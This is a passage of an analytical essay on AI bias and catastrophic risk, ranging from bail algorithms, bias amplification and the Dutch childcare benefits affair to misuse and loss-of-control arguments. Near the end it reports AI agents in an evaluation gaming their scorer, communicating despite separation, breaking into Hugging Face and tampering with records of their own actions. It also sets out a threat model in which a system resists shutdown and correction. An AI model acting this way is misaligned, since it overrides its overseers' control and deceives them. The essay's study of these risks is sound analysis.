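The judges released 73.6 percent of defendants. The researchers estimate that if the city had released the same number but chosen them by the model's ranking, missed court dates would have fallen by 24.7 percent. Alternatively, the city could have jailed 15.4 percent of defendants instead of 26.4 percent without increasing missed dates. The judges seem to have reacted to details with little predictive value, since a second model trained only to imitate their decisions did better than they did.

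Members of minority groups made up 88.9 percent of the people the judges jailed and 90.1 percent of those the model would have jailed at the same release rate, a difference too small to mean much. The minority share fell only when the researchers added a rule that capped it, and the model still beat the judges at preventing missed court dates. Using the model to reduce racial disparity therefore depends on someone choosing to add such a rule. A city could also use the model to jail fewer people. If it cut the jail population by 42 percent and the minority share stayed near 90 percent, about two in five of the minority defendants now jailed would stay out of jail.

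Nobody knows whether the people whom judges jailed would have come to court, so these estimates assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But a judge may have seen something in the courtroom that the records lack. As a check, the researchers tried the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. More than half of the estimated reduction in missed dates remained. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) describes the missing outcomes for jailed defendants as a basic obstacle to measuring discrimination by bail algorithms.

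The simulation also assumed that judges would follow the model. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A recommendation can also change a decision for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024), a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50 percent in borderline cases, probably because judges expected less blame if a released defendant went on to commit a violent crime.

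Even with these doubts, the bail study is strong evidence against the assumption that automation must deepen inequality. It also somewhat supports the injustice framing, because the process the model improved on was already jailing people for poor reasons.

### Bias amplification

Other models exaggerate the patterns they learn, so their output shows a larger disparity between groups than the data they learned from. Researchers call this bias amplification. Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured it in photo-labeling software in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017). They trained a model on pictures of people doing things, labeled with the activity and whether the person was a man or a woman, and then gave it new pictures of the same kind.

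Their bias score for an activity is a simple proportion:

b(activity, women) = images of women doing it / images of women or men doing it

Women dominate an activity if this score is above one half. The amplification is the score in the model's predictions minus the score in the training data, and the researchers averaged it over all the activities. Some of the largest changes were these:

| Activity | Share of men in the training images | Share of men in the model's predictions |
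|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 33% | 16% |
| Serving | 40% | 12% |
| Tuning | 88% | 100% |

The average over 212 activities was much smaller, at 5 percentage points. It rose to 7.2 points for activities in which one sex made up at least 70 percent of the training images.

This can happen without any extra prejudice. Suppose a model is given 100 pictures of people cooking, 67 of them women, and can identify the person's sex in only half. If it labels everyone in the other half "woman", it will be right 67 percent of the time. If it labels a random 67 percent of them "woman" and the rest "man", it will be right only 56 percent of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). A model trained for accuracy therefore learns to answer "woman" whenever the person's sex is unclear, and finds about 16 men where there were 33. This example is invented, but its result is close to the actual figure for cooking.

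Zhao and colleagues then required the model's predictions, taken together, to stay close to the proportions in the training data. This removed 40 to 48 percent of the amplification with almost no loss of accuracy. Existing inequality can explain why two thirds of the cooks in the photographs were women, but not the rise to 84 percent in the model's predictions, which came from how the model turned uncertainty into answers. The correction doesn't change the original two thirds, so someone who objects to that proportion needs a different remedy.

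Image generators also seem to amplify bias, though the measurements are harder to interpret. Preethi Seshadri, Sameer Singh and Yanai Elazar, in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), compared Stable Diffusion's output with its training images. Much of the apparent amplification came from a mismatch between researchers' short prompts and the longer captions in the training data, and the amplification shrank considerably when they accounted for that mismatch.

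In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Douglas Guilbeault, Solène Delecourt and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan compared online media with American census data. In the census, working women are not systematically younger than working men, but online pictures and videos show women as younger across occupations. When ChatGPT wrote résumés, it made women younger and less experienced than men, and when it rated résumés, it favoured older men. In this case, the distortion exists in the media before any model learns from it, and the model carries it into a new task. The hiring audit by Karvonen and Marks, also from 2025, found gaps in favour of women and Black candidates, so not all systems tend to amplify old stereotypes.

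### Feedback from machines to people

An exaggerated output does more damage if people learn from it. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 percent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose "sad" 65 percent of the time.

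Fifty new people then did the task with the network. On each trial, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. The share of first answers that were "sad" rose on average from 49.9 percent to 56.3 percent, and reached 61.4 percent in the last block of trials. The effect size was 0.84 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large.

The study includes a human comparison, which most research on biased AI lacks. In a parallel version, people studied the first group's answers in place of the network. They showed no reliable increase in bias, and the people who later worked with their answers didn't become more biased either. Participants changed their minds in 33 percent of disagreements with the AI, but in only 11 percent of disagreements with a person. Part of the AI's greater influence came from its label. When the researchers presented human answers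 as an AI's, "sad" answers rose to 54.6 percent by the last block.

The researchers also found when the network amplifies bias. Trained on correct labels with 3 percent switched towards "sad", it had a bias of 3 percent. When they gave it random labels with the same slight lean, it called every group of faces sad. This fits the cooking example, because the network had nothing useful to learn from the faces and its best strategy was to choose the more common answer every time.

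Glickman and Sharot repeated the test with pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion. The pictures showed White men 85 percent of the time, though men of any race make up only 44.3 percent of financial managers in the United States. Participants picked the most likely financial manager from six faces, choosing the White man 32.4 percent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2 percent afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise, and the difference between the groups had an effect size of 0.46.

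Nobody knows how long these changes last. The experiments also did not test a full feedback loop, in which a new model is trained on data from people the first one influenced. And an algorithm can improve people's judgments as well as bias them. In another task, people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, and working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. But the face experiment is good evidence that the technology adds harm, because the same small bias did not grow when it passed only between people.

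### Faces that the software gets wrong

Some disparities in AI systems are not copied from human judgements. *Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Across the three systems, the highest error rate was 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women.

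A human clerk would rarely misread the sex of a third of the Black women in a set of official portraits, so nearly all of the error was new. It arose because developers trained and tested such software mostly on lighter faces, and nobody with the power to delay a release seems to have noticed or cared. The injustice framing explains that neglect well, but the companies also reduced the errors quickly. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a 2019 paper, *Actionable Auditing*, all three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17 and 31 percentage points.

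Police use the software to recognise who a person is, which is a different task from guessing the person's sex. The American standards agency NIST tested 189 recognition algorithms in 2019, and many of them produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some ethnic groups as for others. Some algorithms developed in China did not have the usual higher rate of false matches for East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training data matters a good deal.

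The best algorithms have improved greatly since then, but police forces don't always use them. In December 2025 the British Home Office disclosed tests of the software that police were using to search their national database. At a low match threshold, the software produced false matches in 0.04 percent of searches for White people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement without significant bias.

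Eyewitnesses also recognise faces of their own race better than others, so human identification is a poor standard for judging facial recognition. But the technology makes the search much larger. A witness can wrongly pick someone out of a line-up of a few people, whereas a database search can produce a suspect who lives hundreds of miles away and had no connection with the case.

### Rejection by a shared model

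Prejudiced recruiters don't all have the same prejudices, so an applicant whom one rejects for an arbitrary reason can try another firm. If every firm uses the same software, the applicant will meet the same problem at each one. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a single arbitrary rejection doesn't necessarily wrong anyone, but that the same system, or several systems built on the same data, can repeatedly shut a person out.

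Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this:

H = observed share of people whom every decision-maker rejects / share expected if decisions were independent

Suppose three employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, 12.5 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of people who apply to all three are rejected by all three. If the employers all use one model with the same criteria, 50 percent are, which is four times as many, so H is 4. Each employer still rejects half of its applicants, so an audit of any one of them would show no change.

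In experiments on credit and census data, models that shared training data generally failed the same individuals more often than models that did not. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. On image tasks, models built on the same foundation model had less similar failures than models trained from scratch on the same small dataset.

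*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million real job applications from the records of pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position compared their play with that of the employer's current staff. Among people who applied to ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4 percent from all ten.

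The average application had a 41.8 percent chance of a negative recommendation. If that chance had applied independently each time, only about 1 in 6,000 people who applied ten times would have failed every time (0.418¹⁰). This is a rough estimate, because some positions were harder to get than others, but the researchers' more careful analysis also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. They estimate that people would need to submit 25 applications, instead of 10, to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1 percent. One likely contributor is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone in several applications.

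For a human baseline, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The rejections followed the pattern that independent decisions would produce. The comparison is useful, but it may overstate what the software added, because real applicants differ more than invented ones and human recruiters might also all reject a candidate who is weak in every respect.

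The same records contain a racial disparity that the company had missed in its own analysis. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5 percent of applications from Black people and 58.3 percent from White people. The ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold that American regulators use to flag possible discrimination. But regulators apply that threshold to each job separately, and 10.6 percent of positions failed it for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. The disparity was there even though Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model and its games contained no names or colleges.

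*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that critics have exaggerated the harm of repeated rejection. If the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one is fixed too, whatever software the employers use. For example, if three candidates apply to two firms that each hire one person, a given candidate's chance of being left out is one third whether or not the firms share a ranking. With a shared ranking, the candidate is left out by coming last, which happens in two of the six possible orders. With separate rankings, the candidate is left out in 12 of the 36 possible combinations. Shared software could also make discrimination easier to find, since investigators would have only one ranking to examine.

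This is a good answer to the claim that a shared model creates unemployment, though it is weaker on the concern that the same person keeps losing. If hiring happened only once, the reason someone came last would make no difference, but people look for work many times in their lives, and a shared model with a stable quirk could place the same person last each time. Employers using separate models would at least spread the bad luck among more people. Hedden and Raghavan themselves accept a different objection, that several independent rankings usually contain more information than one equally good ranking, so a shared model may pass over people whom some employer should have tried.

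### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Audits and experiments can isolate one mechanism at a time, but in the Netherlands a harsh law, official prejudice and a risk model together ruined families and brought down a government.

The Dutch tax authority, which pays parents an allowance towards childcare, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros (DutchNews.nl, *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal*, 2021). Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

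The authority used what it called a risk classification model to select applications for closer inspection. According to an account published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality. A civil servant then examined the high-scoring applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials were not told why the model had selected a particular family.

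The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018. Parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face checks, as NL Times reported in *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). But the worst damage came from how officials and courts interpreted the law, rather than from selection alone. Until 2019, parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's allowance, and the country's highest administrative court upheld this.

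An invented example illustrates the relative effects of selection and punishment. Suppose two families each receive €10,000 a year and each fail to document €500 of costs. The immigrant family has a 20 percent chance of being checked and the Dutch family has a 10 percent chance. If the authority reclaims only the undocumented €500, their expected losses are €100 and €50. If it reclaims the full €10,000, they are €2,000 and €1,000. The biased selection doubles the immigrant family's expected loss, while the repayment rule multiplies both families' losses by twenty. With a fair model and the same rule, the Dutch state would still have ruined innocent people, though the harm would have fallen more evenly on immigrant and Dutch families.

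Officials also discriminated without the model. In 2014 they stopped payments to several hundred families, many with an immigrant background, because they suspected the families' childminding agency. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the authority separately used nationality data in its work against organised fraud, a use that the data protection regulator also found unlawful. Someone also had to choose nationality as one of the model's indicators. Amnesty, quoted by DutchNews.nl (2021), said that this choice "reveals the assumptions held by the designer, developer and/or user of the system" about which nationalities commit fraud.

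Most of the affair therefore fits the injustice framing. The automation mainly added reach and concealment. The model could score every application in the country, and its high scores, which came without reasons, made suspicions look like technical findings. Since the model learned from applications that officials had already judged incorrect, it could also apply their past suspicions to new applicants. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports the view of the regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, that the authority had used an algorithm unlawfully and so infringed people's right to equal treatment. It is harder to say how much of the doubled selection rate was due to the model and how much to officials, because there is no record of whom the officials would have chosen without it.

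The scandal made the problem widely known but did not end it. The regulator's annual report for 2023 found that "very little has changed" in the government's use of such algorithms, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In May 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile citizens for fraud detection, NL Times reported in *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

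Australia's Robodebt scheme, often mentioned together with the Dutch case, involved no machine learning or ethnic profiling. From 2015 the government compared the income welfare recipients reported every two weeks with their yearly income in tax records. Where the two didn't match, it spread the yearly figure evenly over the year. A student who earned A$26,000 between January and June, then correctly reported no income while on benefits from July to December, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every two weeks all year and to owe money for the second half.

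The law did not allow the government to prove a debt in this way, and one of its own departments had received legal advice to that effect before the scheme began. Before the government gave up the practice in late 2019, it wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. An official could have made the same mistake by hand for one person, but automation let the government repeat it hundreds of thousands of times and left each recipient to prove that the debt was false. The victims were poor, and ministers probably would not have tolerated such a crude method for collecting tax from the rich. But the central fault was an unlawful calculation, which an audit for racial bias would not have caught.

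### The dispute over the mirror

People who describe these harms often call AI a mirror of society. The philosopher Shannon Vallor develops this image in *The AI Mirror* (2024). She argues that AI systems reflect the human thought in records people have left behind, rather than thinking as people do. These mirrors mostly show the past and the people who produced the records, and they can enlarge some features and shrink others. Vallor warns that a society that relies on them for its decisions will keep repeating its past.

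Vallor's version can account for the cooking pictures and the pale financial managers, but the everyday version, in which biased data produce biased decisions, cannot. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argues against the everyday version in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021). Developers make many choices after collecting the data, and these also affect who bears the errors. One of her examples is compression, which deletes most of a model's internal connections so that it can run on a phone. Compression may barely change overall accuracy while sharply increasing errors for groups that were rare in the training data. Two models trained on the same data can therefore treat a minority quite differently.

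Hooker worries that blaming bias on data from an unjust society gives developers an excuse not to fix it. Two results support her. Zhao and colleagues roughly halved bias amplification without changing the data, and the makers of the hospital software removed most of its disparity by predicting something other than cost. A vendor who knows of an easy correction and doesn't use it can't reasonably blame past injustice for the result.

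An institution can also make the opposite excuse, that bias is a technical fault. It can then repair its model, publish a good audit and go on treating people as badly as before. If Dutch officials had deleted nationality from their model in 2014 but kept the repayment rule, they could have claimed the system was fairer while still taking €10,000 from families over a missing €500.

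## Can catastrophic AI risk be explained as existing injustice?

Investigators could trace the harm in the Dutch benefits affair back to its causes because the affair left records. A catastrophe that has not happened has no records to study, so the best substitute is to go through the feared chain of events and ask which steps depend on an unjust society.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two main routes to catastrophe. People could use AI to kill on a huge scale, deliberately or by accident, or AI systems could escape human control and pursue goals that conflict with human survival.

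### Misuse for mass harm

The table follows their account of deliberate misuse and spells out what each step takes for granted.

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| 1. Someone wants to kill a great many people. | Such people exist, and would choose a disease or a chemical over a bomb. |
| 2. An AI system gives them knowledge that only experts used to have. | They lacked knowledge more than money, equipment or practice, and the system's safeguards fail. |
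| 3. They turn the knowledge into a weapon. | The advice is correct, they can follow it in a laboratory, and they can get the materials. |
| 4. The weapon kills on a huge scale. | It spreads faster than governments and health services can respond. |

Extinction would also require that no group of people anywhere survives, which is a much stronger assumption than mass death.

Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers used an AI system built for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Turning a list of molecules into a weapon would still take much more work, and most of the doubt about this route concerns steps 2 and 3.

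Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested those two steps with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, the participants spent eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the newest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Of the 77 people with the models, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6 percent) without them. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

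The models did seem to help people get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the participants with models reached that stage. At growing cells, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit. On the task of analysing genetic sequences, the models often gave wrong answers. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

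So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot from mid-2025 could not turn most amateurs into competent virologists in one summer. It doesn't show that later models are equally unhelpful, or how much a trained biologist who can recognise a wrong answer would gain.

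### Loss of human control

The other route is a more detailed version of Bostrom's argument about a machine with a trivial goal.

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| 1. Developers build a system whose goal differs from what they want. | Nobody can state human wishes precisely enough, or check what a trained system is aiming at. |
| 2. It pursues other aims along the way, such as gaining resources and staying switched on. | These aims help with almost any goal, and the system plans well enough to find them. |
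| 3. It improves itself until it far surpasses people. | Each improvement makes the next one easier. |
| 4. It resists when people notice the fault and try to correct it. | Correction would interfere with its goal, and it acts to prevent that. |
| 5. People cannot regain control. | Superior planning and persuasion are enough to overcome human control of electricity, chips and weapons. |

Step 2, known as instrumental convergence, explains how a system could be dangerous without malice. It might resist being switched off because it couldn't then finish its task.

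Critics mostly attack the later steps. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, holds that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create a superintelligent system. But Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that AI could conceivably cause extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. On step 5, Swoboda and colleagues discuss the objection that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, and so would have a reason to keep them alive. They reply that a system much better than people at planning and manipulation would probably find a way round this. That is possible, but the reply assumes that intelligence can substitute for factories and power stations, which is a large part of what critics dispute.

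Recent evidence concerns the early steps. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves, through a test of hacking ability. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and many of the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

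The agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that breaking into Hugging Face was outside their task. Some also tampered with the records of their own actions, though METR found only small trials of this. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

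This supports steps 1 and 2. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, but the agents pursued a passing score, and cooperation and concealment were useful for getting one. However, OpenAI had set these agents to hack, and they were trying to pass a test rather than gain power for its own sake. People also did not lose control permanently. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, although OpenAI reports that agents went on to compromise more of its own systems. METR's inquiry did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

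Neither the biology trial nor the break-in gives a probability of catastrophe. Each tests one part of the chain of events that could lead to one, so anyone who infers extinction or safety from either result has to rely on argument for the rest. They also don't show how far injustice is to blame.

### The case for reading catastrophe as injustice

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the best-known version of this reading. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) argued that the superintelligence in the warnings, which stops at nothing to reach its goal, behaves like a technology company. He wrote that the people who imagined it had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" (quoted in Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization*, December 2017). He argued that the machines to worry about already existed as corporations,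 which lack remorse and insight into their own conduct.

In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander objected that Chiang's argument is like saying that stars are the real fusion power plants, so nobody will ever build one on Earth. Chiang may well have explained why this particular fear appeals to people in Silicon Valley, but neither his comparison nor the resemblance to religious end-times stories settles whether the danger is real.

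His comparison supports the injustice framing better if corporations, which build the AI systems, are treated as a cause of the danger instead of a rival to it. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* makes this connection in response to the claim that anyone could unplug a dangerous AI. By the time a model could threaten humanity, it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and its owners would resist losing it. The article suggests that unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier. This could happen even if the model had no desire to survive, because shareholders would want to keep it running.

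Competition also pushes companies to take risks. Critch and Krueger list unsafe development races among the social conditions that could lead to disaster. Suppose two companies each need six months to test a new model properly. If only one skips the tests, it takes the other's customers, so both may skip them even though both would prefer that everyone tested. People outside the companies bear most of the risk and have no say in the decision.

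Outsiders also have little power to find out what went wrong. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and praised its openness, but OpenAI had invited them, set the dates they could examine, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it says that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected "judgment calls" in drafting and editing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to trace such behaviour to particular training runs. An industry is poorly placed to catch serious faults, whatever their origin, when the company being investigated decides how much investigators see.

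The damage from a disaster would also be unequal. Only 51.5 percent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022, and countries there average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America, according to Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries*. If an engineered epidemic struck, many hospitals there would already be short of power. *Will AI resilience protect developing nations* raises the possibility that insurgents in a conflict zone could get hold of a model released by a company that had considered only rich countries.

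Poorer countries often cannot check the AI systems they import. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) noted that Africa still had no dedicated AI safety institute, while the United States, Britain, Japan and several other countries were setting them up. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* points out that a country that cannot test a model has to rely on safety evidence produced elsewhere. That evidence may not hold for the country's own languages and institutions. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, call people without a say in the rules the "wretched of AI", after the anti-colonial writer Frantz Fanon. They expect weak regulation to harm historically disadvantaged groups most.

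Unequal exposure applies only to disasters that some people survive, because if everyone dies, nobody was better protected than anybody else. It would still be unjust for some people to gamble with other people's lives, since a farmer in Malawi would die for a product that made money for investors in California. But the injustice of imposing a danger on others doesn't explain why the product is dangerous.

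Concern about catastrophe is also found outside rich countries. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) discuss how countries of the global South could help prevent an AI catastrophe, and call the worry about misaligned systems "well-grounded". Crawford's 2016 point about affluent white men may describe who was loudest then, but they are not the only people who find the danger credible.

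### The Argument from Human Frailty

Corporate greed and weak regulators are examples of a broader class of human failings. Some critics of catastrophe talk argue that dealing with such failings would make research on superintelligence largely unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty, and count ignorance, bias, carelessness and selfishness as frailties, in organisations as well as individuals. In slightly simplified form, the argument runs:

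1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce the threat by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore people can reduce the threat in that way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce these frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend heavily on studying superintelligence or an AI takeover.

The conclusion is that there is little need for such spending.

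Swoboda and colleagues think premise 5 is the weakest. People may have to study the scenarios that the argument dismisses to know which failings matter most. For example, a regulator who wants to stop companies from releasing models carelessly needs to know what a careless release could do and which tests would reveal the danger.

They also doubt premise 1. Several research teams could each act responsibly and still make discoveries that become dangerous when someone combines them. A defender may answer that failing to foresee the combination is a frailty. But if every mistake counts as frailty, premise 1 is true of any technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

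Another problem with Premise 2 is that even if an AI catastrophe requires human frailty, relying on people to change could be a poor way to prevent one, because people have been ignorant and selfish throughout recorded history. Similarly, a house fire needs oxygen, but nobody prevents house fires by removing the air. Swoboda and colleagues raise a related concern, asking whether people can overcome their limitations well enough, given that they may not get a second chance after a mistake with superintelligence.

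One of the co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so he is not neutral. Their objections are still sound, and they accept that reducing familiar human failings would reduce many serious AI risks. The argument fails only when it is used to justify doing nothing else.

### The same system in a just society

To separate what injustice contributes to the danger from what the technology contributes, we can ask whether the danger would remain if a just society built exactly the same AI system. In that society, no group would have less protection or less say than another, companies would pay for the harm they cause, and regulators could inspect whatever they need to.

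The risk from misaligned goals would largely remain even if institutions were fair, because fairness does not by itself make it easier to specify a goal or check what a system has learned. Critch and Krueger call one version "unrecognized misalignment", in which people deploy a system they wrongly think shares their aims. A publicly owned laboratory trying to cure malaria could make that mistake. The laboratory could also accidentally give its agents impossible tasks, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face.

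In reckless deployment, by contrast, a company knows, or could easily find out, that its system is dangerous, but releases it because a rival is close behind and other people will suffer most of the harm. If the company had to pay for the damage and its rival had to pass the same tests, it would lose most of its motive to do this.

Real cases can combine the two, and the answer then depends on how good the tests are. In an invented example, 10 percent of new systems have a dangerous goal. Companies in a race skip testing half the time, while the just society always tests and never releases a system that fails.

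| | Companies in a race release a dangerous system | The just society releases a dangerous system |
|---|---|---|
| Tests catch 80 percent of dangerous systems | 6 percent of the time | 2 percent of the time |
| Tests catch 20 percent of dangerous systems | 9 percent of the time | 8 percent of the time |

Fairer institutions remove two thirds of the danger when tests are good, but about a ninth when tests are poor, because the society then releases dangerous systems in good faith. People who hold the two framings probably disagree mainly about how good the tests are. Those who think existing methods would work if companies used them have good reason to blame the companies, while those who think nobody yet knows how to detect a dangerous goal have reason to fear even a conscientious developer.

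Existing injustice can partly explain the risk of misuse. A just society would presumably produce fewer people who want to commit mass murder, but it might still produce some. Suppose 1,000 people want to start an epidemic and 10 of them have the skill. If AI raises the number with the skill to 100, and social reform then halves both numbers, 50 people will have both the desire and the skill, five times as many as before AI.

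A critic could object that the test is unfair because a just society might never build such a system, since companies are hurrying to build it for profit and power. Not building it would be the simplest protection, and Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer: "don't build one." But the objection explains why the system exists, not why it is dangerous. A just society would have its own reasons to want a machine that could cure diseases and end poverty, and it would need to know about the danger before it could decide not to build one.

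It's unclear how much recklessness contributed to the July break-in. METR agreed with OpenAI not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked, so its report can't show whether a less hurried lab would have kept the agents apart.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In the argument so far, catastrophe has meant a single terrible event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which an existential catastrophe is abrupt and usually caused by a superintelligence. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a further shock, which a healthier society would have survived, causes a collapse from which it never recovers. She compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to harm that may be irreversible.

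The two hypotheses differ in their causal structure. In the decisive case, disruption from a single source quickly reaches every important system, and nothing slows it down. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each damage one part of society, such as the economy or politics, and that damage makes the other parts more fragile.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. By then, fabricated videos have made public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent of people control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens constantly and unfairly single out some groups for scrutiny. Then an AI-driven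 cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

Kasirzadeh considers the obvious objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic illustrates rapid spread, but it is a poor example of permanent damage because economies recovered. She does not estimate how likely the scenario is, and calls for computer simulations to develop the idea. The scenario is coherent, but so far there is little direct evidence for it.

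This argument brings the two framings closer together. If discrimination and surveillance weaken the trust that a society needs in a crisis, then reducing them also reduces existential risk, and researchers in AI ethics and AI safety have a shared task. Critch and Krueger made a similar suggestion in 2020, writing that today's problems of fairness and accountability could become matters of survival as AI grows more powerful. The result of the counterfactual test is also clearest here, since a society with less inequality and more trustworthy institutions would enter a crisis in much better condition, even with the same software.

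But the accumulative hypothesis only partly connects catastrophic risk to existing injustice. Many of the harms in the scenario, such as fabricated videos and automated cyberattacks, are not old injustices. Kasirzadeh also says that not every social risk has existential implications, and her argument would give no extra weight to those that don't. The Netherlands went on functioning after the benefits affair, so the hypothesis counts the affair as a small loss of public trust. The parents and most writers in the injustice camp consider it a grave wrong, whether or not it brought civilisation closer to collapse.

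The accumulative hypothesis does not replace the decisive one either. Kasirzadeh wants a network of sector regulators that share their findings to guard against accumulative risk, and central international oversight of the most advanced systems, similar to controls on nuclear weapons, to guard against decisive risk. The sector regulators could spot a benefits agency that was accusing innocent people, and would have good reason to stop it under either framing. They would be much less likely to notice a misaligned system that behaved well until it was too powerful to stop.

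## Does talk of catastrophe obscure present injustice?

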